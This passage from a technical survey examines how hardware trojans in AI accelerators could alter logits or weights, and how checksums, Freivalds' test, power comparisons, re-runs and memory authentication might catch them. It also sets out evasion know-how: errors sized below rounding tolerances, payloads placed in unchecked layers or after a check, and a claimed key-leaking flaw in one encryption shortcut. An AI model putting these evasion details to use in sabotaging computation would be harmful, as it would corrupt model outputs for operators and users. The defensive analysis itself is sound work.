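|---|---|---|
| AMD MI100, 32-bit inputs | One product at a time, rounding each time | 1 |
| AMD MI100, 16-bit inputs (FP16) | All four products together, then rounds once | 1.00000024 |
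| NVIDIA V100 | Keeps 24 bits and cuts off the rest | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100 | Keeps 25 bits and cuts off the rest | 1.00000024 |

Ignoring small differences would also hide a small payload, which may be enough for an attacker when two logits are nearly equal. A better solution is to compare the chip with a reference that rounds exactly as it does. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of several generations of NVIDIA hardware. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for three AMD generations. They worked out the rounding rules from specially chosen numbers, then ran 10 million random sets of inputs and corrected the models until every bit matched.

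Testers need to use such reference models with care. An earlier study had reported that the MI100 keeps three extra bits, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds 16-bit products exactly. A tester who relied on the earlier description would have wrongly suspected a sound chip. Each model also covers only one matrix instruction, but a layer uses many, so the tester has to reproduce the order in which the GPU's software combines the results. The researchers learned the rules from real chips, so the reference would include the effects of any trojan that was always active in those chips.

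### Why the test data misses the trigger

Even a perfect reference can't expose a payload that stays off. If a trigger fires on one ordinary picture in a billion, a test with 50,000 pictures has a 0.005% chance of setting it off. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three billion pictures, which would take 35 days at 1,000 a second. A trigger that needs a special mark may never fire on ordinary pictures at all.

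Testing with more random data is therefore a poor way to find a Trojan. A buyer can do better with the targeted tests described earlier, such as setting the clock forward. A designer can also choose inputs that exercise rarely used wires, but a buyer can't do this because they don't have the circuit design.

### Can normal variation hide a small trojan?

Power measurements could reveal a trojan even if its payload never runs, because the circuit that detects the trigger also uses power. Amgain and colleagues dismiss this possibility for HAMLOCK, arguing that normal variation easily masks an overhead of 0.01%. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* similarly calls its trojans stealthy. They add at most 0.30% to the logic of an FPGA accelerator and less than 0.025 watts to its power use.

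The argument is sound if the tester measures only a chip's total power. No two chips have exactly the same transistors, so one may draw 10% more current than another from the same production run. Repeating the measurement averages out electrical noise but doesn't remove this difference.

One reply is to compare parts of the same chip. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, activate one region at a time and calculate the relative difference between the currents of two regions, *A* and *B*:

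difference = (current in *A* − current in *B*) ÷ current in *A*

Suppose two identical regions normally draw 100 milliamps each, and a trojan in region *A* adds 2%.

| Chip | Region *A* | Region *B* | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, clean | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| High-current, clean | 110 | 110 | 220 | 0% |
| Typical, with trojan | 102 | 100 | 202 | 2% |
| Low-current, with trojan | 91.8 | 90 | 181.8 | 2% |

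The altered chips can be told from the clean ones by the differences but not by the totals. In simulations, Du and colleagues detected trojans smaller than 0.01% of the circuit's area about 94% of the time in an arithmetic circuit and 93% of the time in a filter. They wrongly flagged 0.9% and 2.3% of clean chips, respectively. Among 10,000 clean chips, the lower rate would mean 90 false alarms.

They also measured ten FPGAs and identified the two that contained a trojan of 0.08%. The clean chips had helped set the threshold, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. Swarup Bhunia worked on both this method and HAMLOCK, which makes HAMLOCK's lack of a power test more disappointing.

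### Comparing thousands of identical units

An accelerator suits this approach because it contains many copies of the same circuit. If an array has 256 equal columns, a trojan that adds 0.01% to the array's power adds about 2.6% to the power of the column that contains it. A buyer can also compare results. The Rubin GPU's 224 streaming multiprocessors should give identical answers, bit for bit, when they run the same instructions in the same order on the same numbers. Comparing their answers needs no outside reference and avoids the rounding problem.

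The comparison works best against a foundry that altered one unit in the layout. If the attacker changed the code for the unit, every copy has the same trojan and the copies match. *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by comparing a circuit's current at different times. A trojan-free circuit should draw the same current whenever it repeats the same work, but a circuit with a trojan that is counting events may not. This can work even if every chip is infected, but the effect of a trojan that does the same thing each time would cancel out.

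A trojan outside the array is also harder to expose, since a memory controller or output circuit has few or no identical copies to compare it with. The trojan must switch during the measurement to be detected. HAMLOCK's comparators should switch on ordinary inputs, but a circuit that stays dormant until it is configured might hardly switch at all.

GPU buyers can run a program on one multiprocessor, but the card's sensors usually report power for much larger parts of the chip. Du and colleagues, by contrast, measured eight separate supply pins on a small FPGA. On a GPU drawing 1,000 watts, an extra 0.025 watts would be 0.0025% of the total. The chip's maker could get finer measurements with special test equipment, but would still need trusted chips or good simulations to decide how much difference is normal.

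Trojans that disguise their power use can also evade software that learns to recognize trojans from power measurements. In *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024) added a few transistors to six simulated encryption trojans to disguise their power use, and the detector's accuracy fell from 92–100% to zero. This result covers one learned detector and doesn't show that the same trick would defeat a comparison between units.

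Opening a chip and photographing its layers can reveal a dormant circuit that power tests miss. But it is expensive, destroys the chips it checks and can't expose a trojan that was already in the layout.

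## Checking the computation while it runs

A test before deployment misses a Trojan if the trigger never appears during the test. A check that runs during normal operation can catch the Trojan when it activates, because it examines the results that the payload changes. But the check's overhead must be low enough to leave it on, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to design a payload that passes it.

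### Checksums for a multiplication

Most of an accelerator's work is matrix multiplication, which is easy to check because adding up rows before multiplying gives the same totals as adding them up afterward. Suppose a table *A* holds the activations for two pictures, one per row, and a table *B* holds the weights of two neurons, one per column:

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
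- The product, *A* times *B*, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these totals by *B* gives the column sums that the product should have:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The product passes, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. A row test works the same way. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these totals gives 41 and 93, which match the row sums of the product.

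| Change to the product | Rows | Column sums (62, 72 expected) | Row sums (41, 93 expected) | Which test catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (19, 22), (43, 50) | 62, 72 | 41, 93 | – |
| One entry rises by 1 | (19, 23), (43, 50) | 62, 73 | 42, 93 | Both |
| +2 and −2 in one column | (19, 24), (43, 48) | 62, 72 | 43, 91 | Row test |
| +2 and −2 in each column, in opposite order | (21, 20), (41, 52) | 62, 72 | 41, 93 | Neither |

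A random fault is unlikely to cause the balanced change in the last row, but an attacker could aim for it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) reports a test with 80 such patterns planted in multiplications on an NVIDIA H100. One published checksum scheme missed all of them, while another, which multiplies each entry by its position before adding, caught them all. In the example, the weighted sum for the first row should be 1 × 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but the altered row gives 1 × 21 + 2 × 20 = 61.

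Position weights also miss some errors. Errors of +1, −2 and +1 in three neighboring columns, for example, cancel in both the plain and the weighted row sum. The weighted scheme still detected this pattern through its column sums, but an attacker can try to design errors that evade any fixed set of weights.

### Freivalds' random test

In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that uses random weights instead. Applied to the altered product in the last row of the table, one round goes like this:

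1. Choose 0 or 1 at random for each column, for example (1, 0).
2. Multiply *B* by this choice, which gives (5, 7).
3. Multiply *A* by that result, which gives (19, 43).
4. Multiply the chip's product by the same choice, which gives (21, 41). The results differ, so the product is wrong.

The choice (0, 1) also exposes the change, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't, so each round catches it half the time. The choice (1, 1) is the same as the earlier row test. Any wrong product has at most a one in two chance of passing a round, so 20 independent rounds would miss an error at most about one time in a million.

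Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, while one round of the test takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, a round takes about 50 million multiplications, or 0.07% of the 69 billion needed to multiply the matrices. Twenty rounds would take about 1.5%.

This advantage disappears when the accelerator multiplies a table of weights by a single list of activations, as it does when a language model writes one token for one user. *Maverick* (2026), a proposal for checking language models that run on someone else's machines, points out that the test then takes about as much work as the calculation itself. The owner can avoid this by computing in advance the part of the test that involves only the weights. When Napolean and colleagues did this for a layer processing one token, their test ran 6.4 times faster.

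But saving that part means reusing the same random choice, and a trojan with access to the choice could defeat the test. If the choice were (1, 0), the trojan could put all its errors in the second column, which the test would ignore. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which concerns calculations on private data, the verifier therefore locks in the GPU's claimed product before drawing the secret random numbers. A trojan of a few thousand gates could not easily exploit a saved choice, but an operator can remove the risk by keeping the choice off the GPU.

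### Rounding and the tolerance

All these tests assume exact arithmetic. Rounding on an accelerator depends on the order in which it adds numbers, so the two sides of a test rarely match exactly, even on a chip without a Trojan. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and a payload that causes only small errors can go undetected.

Suppose a language model calculates 128,000 logits of around 20 and stores them in bfloat16. Near 20, neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding typically changes a logit by about 0.036. These errors partly cancel when the checker adds up the logits, but the total is still typically off by:

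0.036 × √128,000 ≈ 13

A trojan that added 2 to the logit for "yes" would be undetectable in that total. Adding the logits in groups of 100 would reduce the typical error in each total to 0.36, small enough to detect the extra 2. The checker would then need 1,280 expected totals instead of one, and calculating them takes about 1% as much work as calculating all the logits again.

The classical formula for the tolerance multiplies the number of additions by the size of the rounding step, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, notes that for 4,096 additions in bfloat16 the result is about 32, so the formula gives no usable tolerance. Khosla instead collected about 80 million row differences from correct multiplications on an NVIDIA Tesla T4, used them to set the tolerance for an estimated one false alarm per million multiplications,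 and then flipped single bits in finished products.

| Flipped bit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Upper four digits after the exponent | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lowest three digits | 0 of 200 |

Flipping two or four of the lowest digits did not change the last result. In a separate sample, flips in these digits changed a value by 0.4% to 3%. A payload that raised a logit from 20 to 20.6 could therefore pass the check, and it would change the answer if that logit was the second highest and the highest was below 20.6.

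Even this tolerance may be too strict for practical use. A language model that performs 500 multiplications per token would set off a false alarm about once every 2,000 tokens. The operator would have to repeat flagged multiplications automatically and investigate only the ones that failed again.

The random test has the same weakness. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) replaces the zeros and ones with random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. In exact arithmetic, a single round would then catch practically every error, since the balanced change would pass only if two random numbers were equal. With rounding, the change also passes if the two numbers are close. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, altered single entries on three makes of chip. Freivalds' test caught none of the changes that were half the size of the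 tolerance and all of those that were one and a half times its size.

Checking earlier leaves less room to hide errors. GPUs usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision and round the total only when they store it. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) calculate in *V-ABFT* that a checksum taken before this last rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. To do this, the operator has to build the check into the multiplication program or have the program output its 32-bit totals.

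Many operators run models with 8-bit integer weights and activations. Integer sums involve no rounding, so the check needs no tolerance. The integer test by Napolean and colleagues caught all 560 error patterns they planted, and its chance of missing any given error is below 1 in 2¹⁴¹. The test covers only the integer multiplication, so a payload could still act when the chip later converts the sums back to decimals.

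Evidence from chips with real faults is less encouraging. In their study of rejected cloud servers, Ma and colleagues also tried a checksum test. They ran it at 32-bit precision because it raised false alarms on healthy servers in bfloat16. The test flagged frequent errors on one faulty server and few or none on the others. They suggest that the missed errors were too small to exceed the test's tolerance or arose outside the matrix multiplications. A trojan designed to stay hidden could escape detection in either way.

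### What the checks cost on a GPU

These checks take longer than you would expect from the number of multiplications they use. GPUs multiply large tables very efficiently, but a check mostly reads numbers from memory and does little with each one. Veit found that running ten random rounds of a check one after another on an H100 took 55% as long as multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 tables. Combining the rounds into one small multiplication reduced this to 8%.

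Checking a multiplication often adds proportionally more time in the layers of real models than it does for large square matrices. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, timed a check that runs after NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication program has finished. With 16-bit numbers, the check took about a quarter as long as a multiplication of large square matrices, but more than twice as long as the multiplication in one language-model layer.

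| Check | Chip | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum built into an integer multiplication (Napolean and colleagues) | H100 | Too small to measure |
| Checksum with an adaptive tolerance (Gao and colleagues) | Huawei Ascend 910B | 12% on average |
| Freivalds' test, 32-bit numbers, *n* = 4,096 (Veit) | H100 | 8.1% |
| Freivalds' test, 32-bit numbers, *n* = 32,768 (Veit) | H100 | 0.5% |
| Freivalds' test, bfloat16, *n* = 32,768 (Veit) | H100 | 2.7% |
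| Exact random test, 8-bit integers, *n* = 16,384 (Napolean and colleagues) | H100 | 49% |
| Exact random test, 8-bit integers, *n* = 65,536 (Napolean and colleagues) | H100 | 11% |
| Check after a 16-bit multiplication, *n* = 16,384 (Napolean and colleagues) | H100 | 25% |
| Check after a 16-bit multiplication, one language-model layer (Napolean and colleagues) | H100 | 225% |

The check with the lowest overhead in the table is also the one known to miss certain kinds of errors. The exact random test has a higher overhead partly because it uses three random choices per check. Using a single choice would cut that overhead by more than half and still miss fewer than one error in 100 trillion.

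Figures for the slowdown across a whole model are harder to find. Napolean and colleagues protected every main multiplication in an 8-bit medical language model, which slowed it by 30%, from 11.4 to 7.9 tokens a second. Most of the delay came from waiting for the host computer after each layer, which a better version might avoid. The test used only one short prompt. *ATTNChecker* (2024) reports that checksums on the attention calculations made each training step about 7% longer.

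Some designers save time by checking only part of the model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that memory speed already limits how fast language models run and that the extra reads for checksums slow them further, so it protects only the layers where the check covers the most faults. This works well against accidental faults, but an attacker who knew which layers the operator checked would put the payload in an unchecked layer.

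### What a checksum takes for granted

A checksum shows that the product is right for the numbers the checker used. If a trojan changes a weight before both the multiplication and the check read it, both use the wrong weight, so their results agree and the check passes. Suppose a trojan on the memory path changes the 8 in *B* to 9. The product becomes (19, 24) and (43, 54), whose rows sum to 43 and 97, and the check computes the same sums from the altered *B*. An owner who had saved the original row totals of *B*, 11 and 15, on a trusted machine would still expect 41 and 93 and would catch the change.

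The check can also come too early. Ahmed and colleagues put their payloads after the last layer's weighted sums, so a checksum on those sums would pass before the trojan changed the logits. A check on the altered logits would catch the payload that adds 255 to one class. Swapping two logits is harder to catch because the sum of a picture's logits stays the same. Each round of Freivalds' test would catch the swap half the time, just as it catches +2 and −2 in the example. To leave no gap, the operator has to check the numbers that the software uses to choose the answer.

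Fast attention programs keep an intermediate product inside the chip and then discard it, so a separate program that runs afterward, such as Napolean and colleagues' check, can't verify it.

A trojan in the chip could interfere with a check that runs on the same chip, so it is safer to let the GPU do most of the computation and have a different processor check it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) takes this approach, running the checks in a protected area of a separate processor. Most of the overhead then comes from moving data. To check the logits of one token, the processor would need 8,192 activations and 128,000 logits. If the weights' part of the random test were saved in advance, each round of checking would take about 136,000 multiplications, compared with a billion to calculate the logits again.

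### Hashing the weights

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. An owner can hash the weights on a trusted machine and compare the result with a fresh hash of the copy in the accelerator's memory. This would reveal changes made to the weights by Rowhammer or malicious software, as long as they were still there when the copy was hashed.

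Hashing the weights takes time, so operators can't repeat it before every calculation. At 22 terabytes a second, a Rubin GPU needs about 13 milliseconds just to read a full 288 GB of memory, longer than many models need to produce a token. An attacker could therefore change a weight after one hash and restore it before the next without being noticed. An attacker who could rewrite both the weights and the stored hash could make them match. Keyed authentication tags, covered in the next section, are meant to prevent this.

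A hash of external memory also misses a trojan that swaps weights while the chip loads them, since the stored copy never changes. The check has to come after the swap, as close as possible to the arithmetic units. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, describe a checker that tests weights as they enter a systolic array, using check bits hidden in the least significant bits of other weights. A secret key determines where the check bits are and which weights they protect, so an attacker without it can't tell which changes would go unnoticed. The check bits take up no extra memory because they replace bits the network hardly needs.

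In one test, 500 well-chosen bit flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, and the check bits restored it to 94.9%. In a design for a small 8-by-8 array of units, the checker detected all single-bit flips, added 0.41% to the area and caused no delays.

Rahaman and colleagues designed SANAI against bit flips, so it provides only indirect evidence about trojans. The check bits cover only the most sensitive layers, and only the highest digits of their weights. The chip also needs the key, so a trojan inserted by the chip's designer could read it. Such a trojan could also change the weights after they pass the check.

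The same principle applies to instructions, which should also arrive unchanged. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) describes a checker for a small RISC-V processor that detects trojans feeding the processor malicious instructions. The checker caught every activation tested, without false alarms, and needed only 72 lookup tables. A similar circuit could protect the processor that controls an accelerator, but it would not suit the arithmetic units, which change the data they receive.

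### Monitoring how the GPU behaves

A monitor can look for unusual activity instead of wrong numbers. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses a GPU's performance counters, which record counts such as the number of instructions run and the amount of data read from memory. These counts are side channels, signals that reveal what a program is doing without showing its data.

ShadowScope records the counters during trusted runs. It compares each later run with this reference, one GPU program at a time, so that a delay in one program doesn't distort the comparison for the others. To find where each program starts and ends, it inserts a short burst of an unusual memory operation before and after it.

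The team tested it on an NVIDIA V100 and an RTX 4060 against four kinds of attack: memory overflows, hijacked programs, Rowhammer and deliberate slowdowns. Under controlled conditions, its best detection rate was 100% and its lowest false alarm rate was zero. A proposed hardware version samples the counters more often and slows programs by 4.6% on average, but the team demonstrated detection for only two classes of attack.

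Almusaddar and colleagues assume an outside attacker with no special privileges, and trust the counters. Neither assumption holds for a trojan built into the GPU. A trojan that slowed the chip would probably show up in the counters, unless it also falsified them or was already active during the reference runs. One that changed a logit would run no extra instructions, so the counters would stay the same. Many operators also turn off access to the counters because attackers can use them to spy on other programs.

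Other monitors track the model's activations. *BARE-AI* (2026) measures statistics such as the share of zeros and the frequency of extreme values to find layers with altered weights. These statistics might reveal a trojan that zeroed a third of the activations, but HAMLOCK would be much harder to detect because it changes only a logit.

### Running the work twice

A more general check is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. This covers every step, including those that aren't matrix multiplications. How much it reveals depends on where the second run happens.

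Repeating a computation on the same chip can expose a transient fault or a counter-triggered trojan, but a permanent fault or a data-triggered trojan may produce the same error each time.

Some chips contain duplicate circuits and compare their results during the computation. In *RedMulE-FT*, Wiese, Tortorella and Item (2025) added duplicate circuits and error-detecting codes to a small matrix-multiplying engine. Protecting only the data path increased the area by 2.3% and reduced uncorrected faults 11-fold. Full protection increased the area by 25.2%, and none of a million simulated faults caused a wrong result. These faults were random and occurred in one place at a time. If an attacker altered the design that the duplicates share, they would all produce the same wrong result, and the comparison would not detect it.

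In *ResiLogic*, Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues (2024) build each copy of a circuit from a different set of logic gates that performs the same function, so a change that forces a wire to 1 may corrupt one copy and leave another correct. In simulations of simple circuits such as adders, this made the design up to five times as resilient to tampering by suppliers and factories. They suggest also using the method in systolic arrays but give no results for a full accelerator.

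A buyer who can't redesign a GPU can still check its results by repeating the computation on another company's GPU. Two different designs are less likely to contain the same trojan than two copies of one design, although they may share a foundry, a memory supplier or a purchased circuit block. Running everything twice would at least double the cost, so an operator would normally repeat only a sample of the computations.

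### How much a sample catches

Suppose an operator picks 1% of requests at random and runs them again on another maker's chip. If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, the sample will include that request 1% of the time, and the attack will succeed unnoticed the other 99%. If the trojan changes 300 answers, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling therefore works well against a trojan that acts repeatedly but poorly against a single well-chosen use. To catch a single triggered request 95% of the time, the operator would have to re-run 95% of all requests. The customer would also receive the wrong answer before the re-run finished, unless the operator held answers back.

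Rare triggers take longer to catch. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and the trojan changes one answer in a million, it changes 100 answers a day. A 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one on the first day and about a 95% chance after three days. The operator has to choose the sample secretly and after the chip has answered, or the attacker could avoid the requests that will be run again.

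These figures assume that the comparison always detects a wrong answer, but chips without Trojans also produce different outputs if they come from different makers, because they round differently or their software has faults. Veit cites a study that ran 87,840 small variations of AI models on five companies' chips. Outputs matched those of an NVIDIA H200 for 99.8% of the models on an AMD MI300X, 99.6% on an Intel chip, 94.9% on a Huawei Ascend 910B and 85.9% on an Apple M4 Pro.

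If ordinary requests disagreed as often as those models did on the AMD chip, the million daily re-runs in the example would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each altered answer they found. To sort these, the operator could give the second chip the first chip's answer token by token and compare the logits at each step. A payload that doubled a logit would stand out from rounding differences, but one that tipped a near-tie would not. Repeating flagged requests on several chips of each design would also help, because a data-triggered trojan should produce the same large difference on every chip that contains it.

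### Which check catches which payload

The table assumes that the payload is active during the check. The last column applies only to requests that the operator re-runs.

| Payload | Checksum or Freivalds' test | Hash of the weights in memory | Performance counters | Re-run on another maker's chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a large error in a multiplication | Yes, though plain checksums miss balanced errors | No | No | Yes, if the error affects the output |
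| Makes an error smaller than the tolerance | No | No | No | Only if it changes the output by more than rounding would |
| Changes weights in memory | Only with totals saved from the true weights | Yes, if the change is still there at the next hash | No | Yes, if the outputs differ enough |
| Swaps weights as the chip loads them | Only with totals saved from the true weights | No | No | Yes, if the outputs differ enough |
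| Changes a logit after the check | No | No | No | Yes, unless the change is tiny |
| Slows the chip | No | No | Probably | Only if the operator compares running times |
| Leaks weights without changing answers | No | No | Only if it adds noticeable memory reads or delays | No |
| Makes multipliers wear out early | Yes, once the errors exceed the tolerance | No | No | Yes, once the errors affect the output |
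| Makes the same error on both machines | Yes, if a trusted processor checks the affected step | No, unless it changes the stored weights | No | No |

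## Encrypting and authenticating weights held in untrusted memory

An authentication tag is much harder to forge than a plain hash because computing one requires a secret key. Several research designs keep that key inside the accelerator and treat the external memory, the wires that lead to it, and in some cases the host computer as untrusted. The accelerator encrypts data before writing it to external memory and checks it when reading it back.

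### A write and a read

The usual procedure relies on AES, a standard cipher that works on 16 bytes at a time, and on XOR (written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same bits restores the original. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022), in *MGX*, describe how a chip writes a block of data:

1. It raises the block's version number, which counts the writes to that address.
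2. It encrypts the address and version number with AES. The result is a pad, a string of random-looking bits.
3. It combines the data with the pad: encrypted data = data ⊕ pad.
4. It uses a second key to calculate a tag from the encrypted data, the address and the version number.
5. It stores the encrypted data and the tag in external memory.

To read the block, the chip regenerates the pad, recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one. If the tags match, it applies the pad again to recover the data. The pad doesn't depend on the data, so the chip can generate it while waiting for the memory to respond.

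The version number keeps pads from repeating. If the chip used one pad for two sets of activations, an eavesdropper could XOR the two encrypted sets to cancel the pad and get the XOR of the unencrypted activations.

### Tampering and replay

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data. Suppose a weight is stored in four bits as 0101, the first bit is its sign, and the pad is 1100:

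0101 ⊕ 1100 = 1001

The attacker can't read the weight but can flip the first bit in memory, giving 0001. The chip then decrypts it:

0001 ⊕ 1100 = 1101

Only the weight's sign has changed. An attacker who knows the number format could flip the highest exponent bit in the same way, and flipping that bit was enough to ruin the classifiers in GPUHammer. The tag exposes the change, because an attacker without the key has about one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing a valid 64-bit tag.

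A tag doesn't prevent replay, in which the attacker saves an old block with its tag and puts both back later. If the owner has since corrected the model, its old weights would still pass the check. The version number is supposed to detect replay, but a general-purpose processor has too many to keep on the chip, so it stores them in the same untrusted memory, where the attacker can restore the old number too.

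The standard remedy is a hash tree. The chip tags groups of version numbers, then groups of those tags, and so on up to a single root that never leaves the chip. With groups of eight and a version number for every 64 bytes, a GPU with 288 GB of memory would need a tree of about 11 levels. In simulations by Hua and colleagues, conventional protection increased memory traffic by 36.1% for inference and 40.4% for training.

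### Counters from the order of computation

An accelerator can avoid most of this traffic because it follows a fixed schedule. In MGX, the chip works out each version number from what it is doing instead of looking it up:

- All the weights share one number, which goes up when the owner loads a new model or a training step updates the weights.
- A layer's activations get a number made from the count of inputs so far and the layer's place in the network.

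When the chip reads the output of layer 3 while processing input 500, it checks the tag using the number for input 500, layer 3. Activations replayed from input 499 fail the check because their tag is based on a different number. The chip needs only a couple of small counters, with no hash tree. In *MgX*, an early version of the work, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) calculate that a 64-bit number with eight bits for the layer would last for 2⁵⁶ inputs before the chip needed a new key. At a million inputs a second, that is more than 2,000 years.

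The method also allows irregular schedules, as long as the chip never uses the same number twice for one address. It should therefore work for a language model's key-value cache, since the model adds each entry only once. Software that reuses the space for another customer would have to change the number. The published tests include BERT but no model that generates text.

The remaining overhead comes from the tags, and larger blocks reduce it. The last column shows how much space 8-byte tags would take up for 288 GB of data.

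| Data covered by each tag | Overhead | Tags for 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 36 GB |
| 512 bytes | 1.6% | 4.5 GB |
| 4 KB tile | 0.2% | 0.56 GB |

The drawback is that the chip has to read a whole block to check any part of it. Lee and colleagues describe a layer that writes its results in tiles of one row by three columns, which the next layer reads in tiles of two by two. To get the four values in a new tile, the chip has to fetch two old tiles, which hold six values. They cite SecureLoop, a search method that chooses better block sizes and has improved performance by up to 33%.

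### Measured slowdowns

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) requires trust in less of the system than MGX does. MGX relies on a protected area of the host processor, whereas a GuardNN chip has no instruction that the host could use to output private data unencrypted. The chip can also sign a record of the weights, input, output and instructions, so the customer can detect if the host ran the wrong steps.

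| Design | Tested in | Protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Simulation | Encryption, tags and hash tree | 28% on average |
| GuardNN | FPGA | Encryption only | 0.2–3.1% |
| GuardNN | Simulation | Encryption and tags | About 5% |
| MGX | Simulation | Encryption and tags | 3.2% running, 4.7% training |

The GuardNN paper gives its average simulated slowdown as 1.05%, but its comparison table lists 1.05 times the normal running time for one network, so the intended figure is probably 5%. On the FPGA, encryption increased the accelerator's area by a larger percentage than its running time. Each of the three AES engines added 8.2% to the number of lookup tables the accelerator used.

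None of these results comes from a manufactured chip, and the simulated memories were slow. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) models a TPU-like chip with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about a thousandth of the Rubin GPU's. It reports a 12.3% speedup over earlier protection schemes, partly from keeping on the chip a single tag for a whole layer or model. But the chip can't finish checking a whole-model tag until it has calculated the answer, so the operator would have to withhold the answer until the check is done.

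### Shortcuts that weaken the protection

Xuan and colleagues also describe attacks on two shortcuts that save work. The first uses one pad for several 16-byte pieces of a block. Neural network data contains many zeros, and an all-zero piece encrypts to the pad itself. An attacker who guesses which piece is all zeros can decrypt the rest of the block.

Their solution, which also appears in Xuan, Wang and colleagues' *SeDA* (2025), combines the shared pad with a different "round key" for each piece. AES derives these round keys from the secret key. The solution seems to have a serious flaw of its own. If two neighboring pieces are both zeros, XORing their encrypted forms cancels the shared pad and leaves the XOR of two round keys. In the 2025 version, these would be successive round keys, and with 128-bit AES an attacker could calculate the secret key from their XOR. The 2026 version mixes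 round keys at random, which makes the calculation harder but still leaks information about the key. Neither paper's security argument covers this case.

The second shortcut XORs all of a layer's tags into one. XOR gives the same result in any order, so if the tags depend only on the data, an attacker can swap two tiles without changing the combined tag. The network then uses the right weights in the wrong places, as in the shuffling attack described earlier. Computing each tag from the tile's address and position as well as its data prevents this.

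### What the addresses still reveal

Encryption and authentication tags don't hide the memory access patterns that reveal a network's structure. For example, an accelerator only reads the weights, but it writes each layer's activations and then reads them back for the next layer, which shows where one layer ends and the next begins. The trojan that Zhao and colleagues put in a memory controller could therefore still detect a new image arriving, but it couldn't recognize the trigger pattern in encrypted data.

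Oblivious RAM, a technique from general-purpose computing, hides the memory access pattern completely but adds a great deal of memory traffic. Lee and colleagues review methods with lower overhead, which shuffle requests around layer boundaries, split layers into smaller ones or add dummy requests. These methods mislead an observer but don't guarantee secrecy. GuardNN and MGX treat a network's structure as public and don't try to hide it.

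### Protecting only some of the weights

Some designs save time by encrypting only the most important weights. Others shuffle the rows and columns of the weight matrices and keep the order secret. Lee and colleagues point out that shuffling doesn't protect customers' inputs or stop fault attacks, and that such methods often lack a mathematical guarantee of security.

Partial encryption is usually defended by showing that the stolen part performs badly on its own. But a thief might be able to improve that part by retraining it, as Brown and colleagues did with heavily compressed models, though nobody appears to have tested their method on partly encrypted weights. Shuffling could also be weak if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the thief could try to match each row with its public counterpart. Brown and colleagues' test of a related defense suggests that matching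 the rows of a whole model would be hard.

Neither method would do much against sabotage, because flipping a weight's top exponent bit can do harm whichever row the weight belongs to.

### What confidential computing protects on a GPU

Confidential computing, a commercial version of these ideas, isolates a customer's program and data from the cloud provider's software. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes GPUs that start only firmware signed by NVIDIA and prove their identity with a key built into the chip. The host and GPU exchange encrypted data, often through a "bounce buffer", a shared area of memory that holds only encrypted copies.

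Protection beyond that link depends on the GPU:

| GPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Unencrypted in the multi-GPU mode | Unencrypted HBM |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Probably unencrypted HBM, but sources conflict |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Single-GPU mode only as of August 2025 | Encrypted memory outside the package |
| Rubin | Part of the protected area | "Protected", according to NVIDIA |

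Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, which matters for trojans. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100, which is closely related to the B200, encrypts its HBM, but its researchers couldn't test one. The newer *CloakLM* instead describes access control, in which the GPU restricts which programs can read the memory but the weights stored there are unencrypted. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) fit this account, since they list encryption of external memory for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights in GPU memory as protected, which could mean either encryption or access control.

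None of these sources describes authentication tags on HBM. The error correction in GPU memory is no substitute because it uses no secret key, so an attacker could calculate matching check bits.

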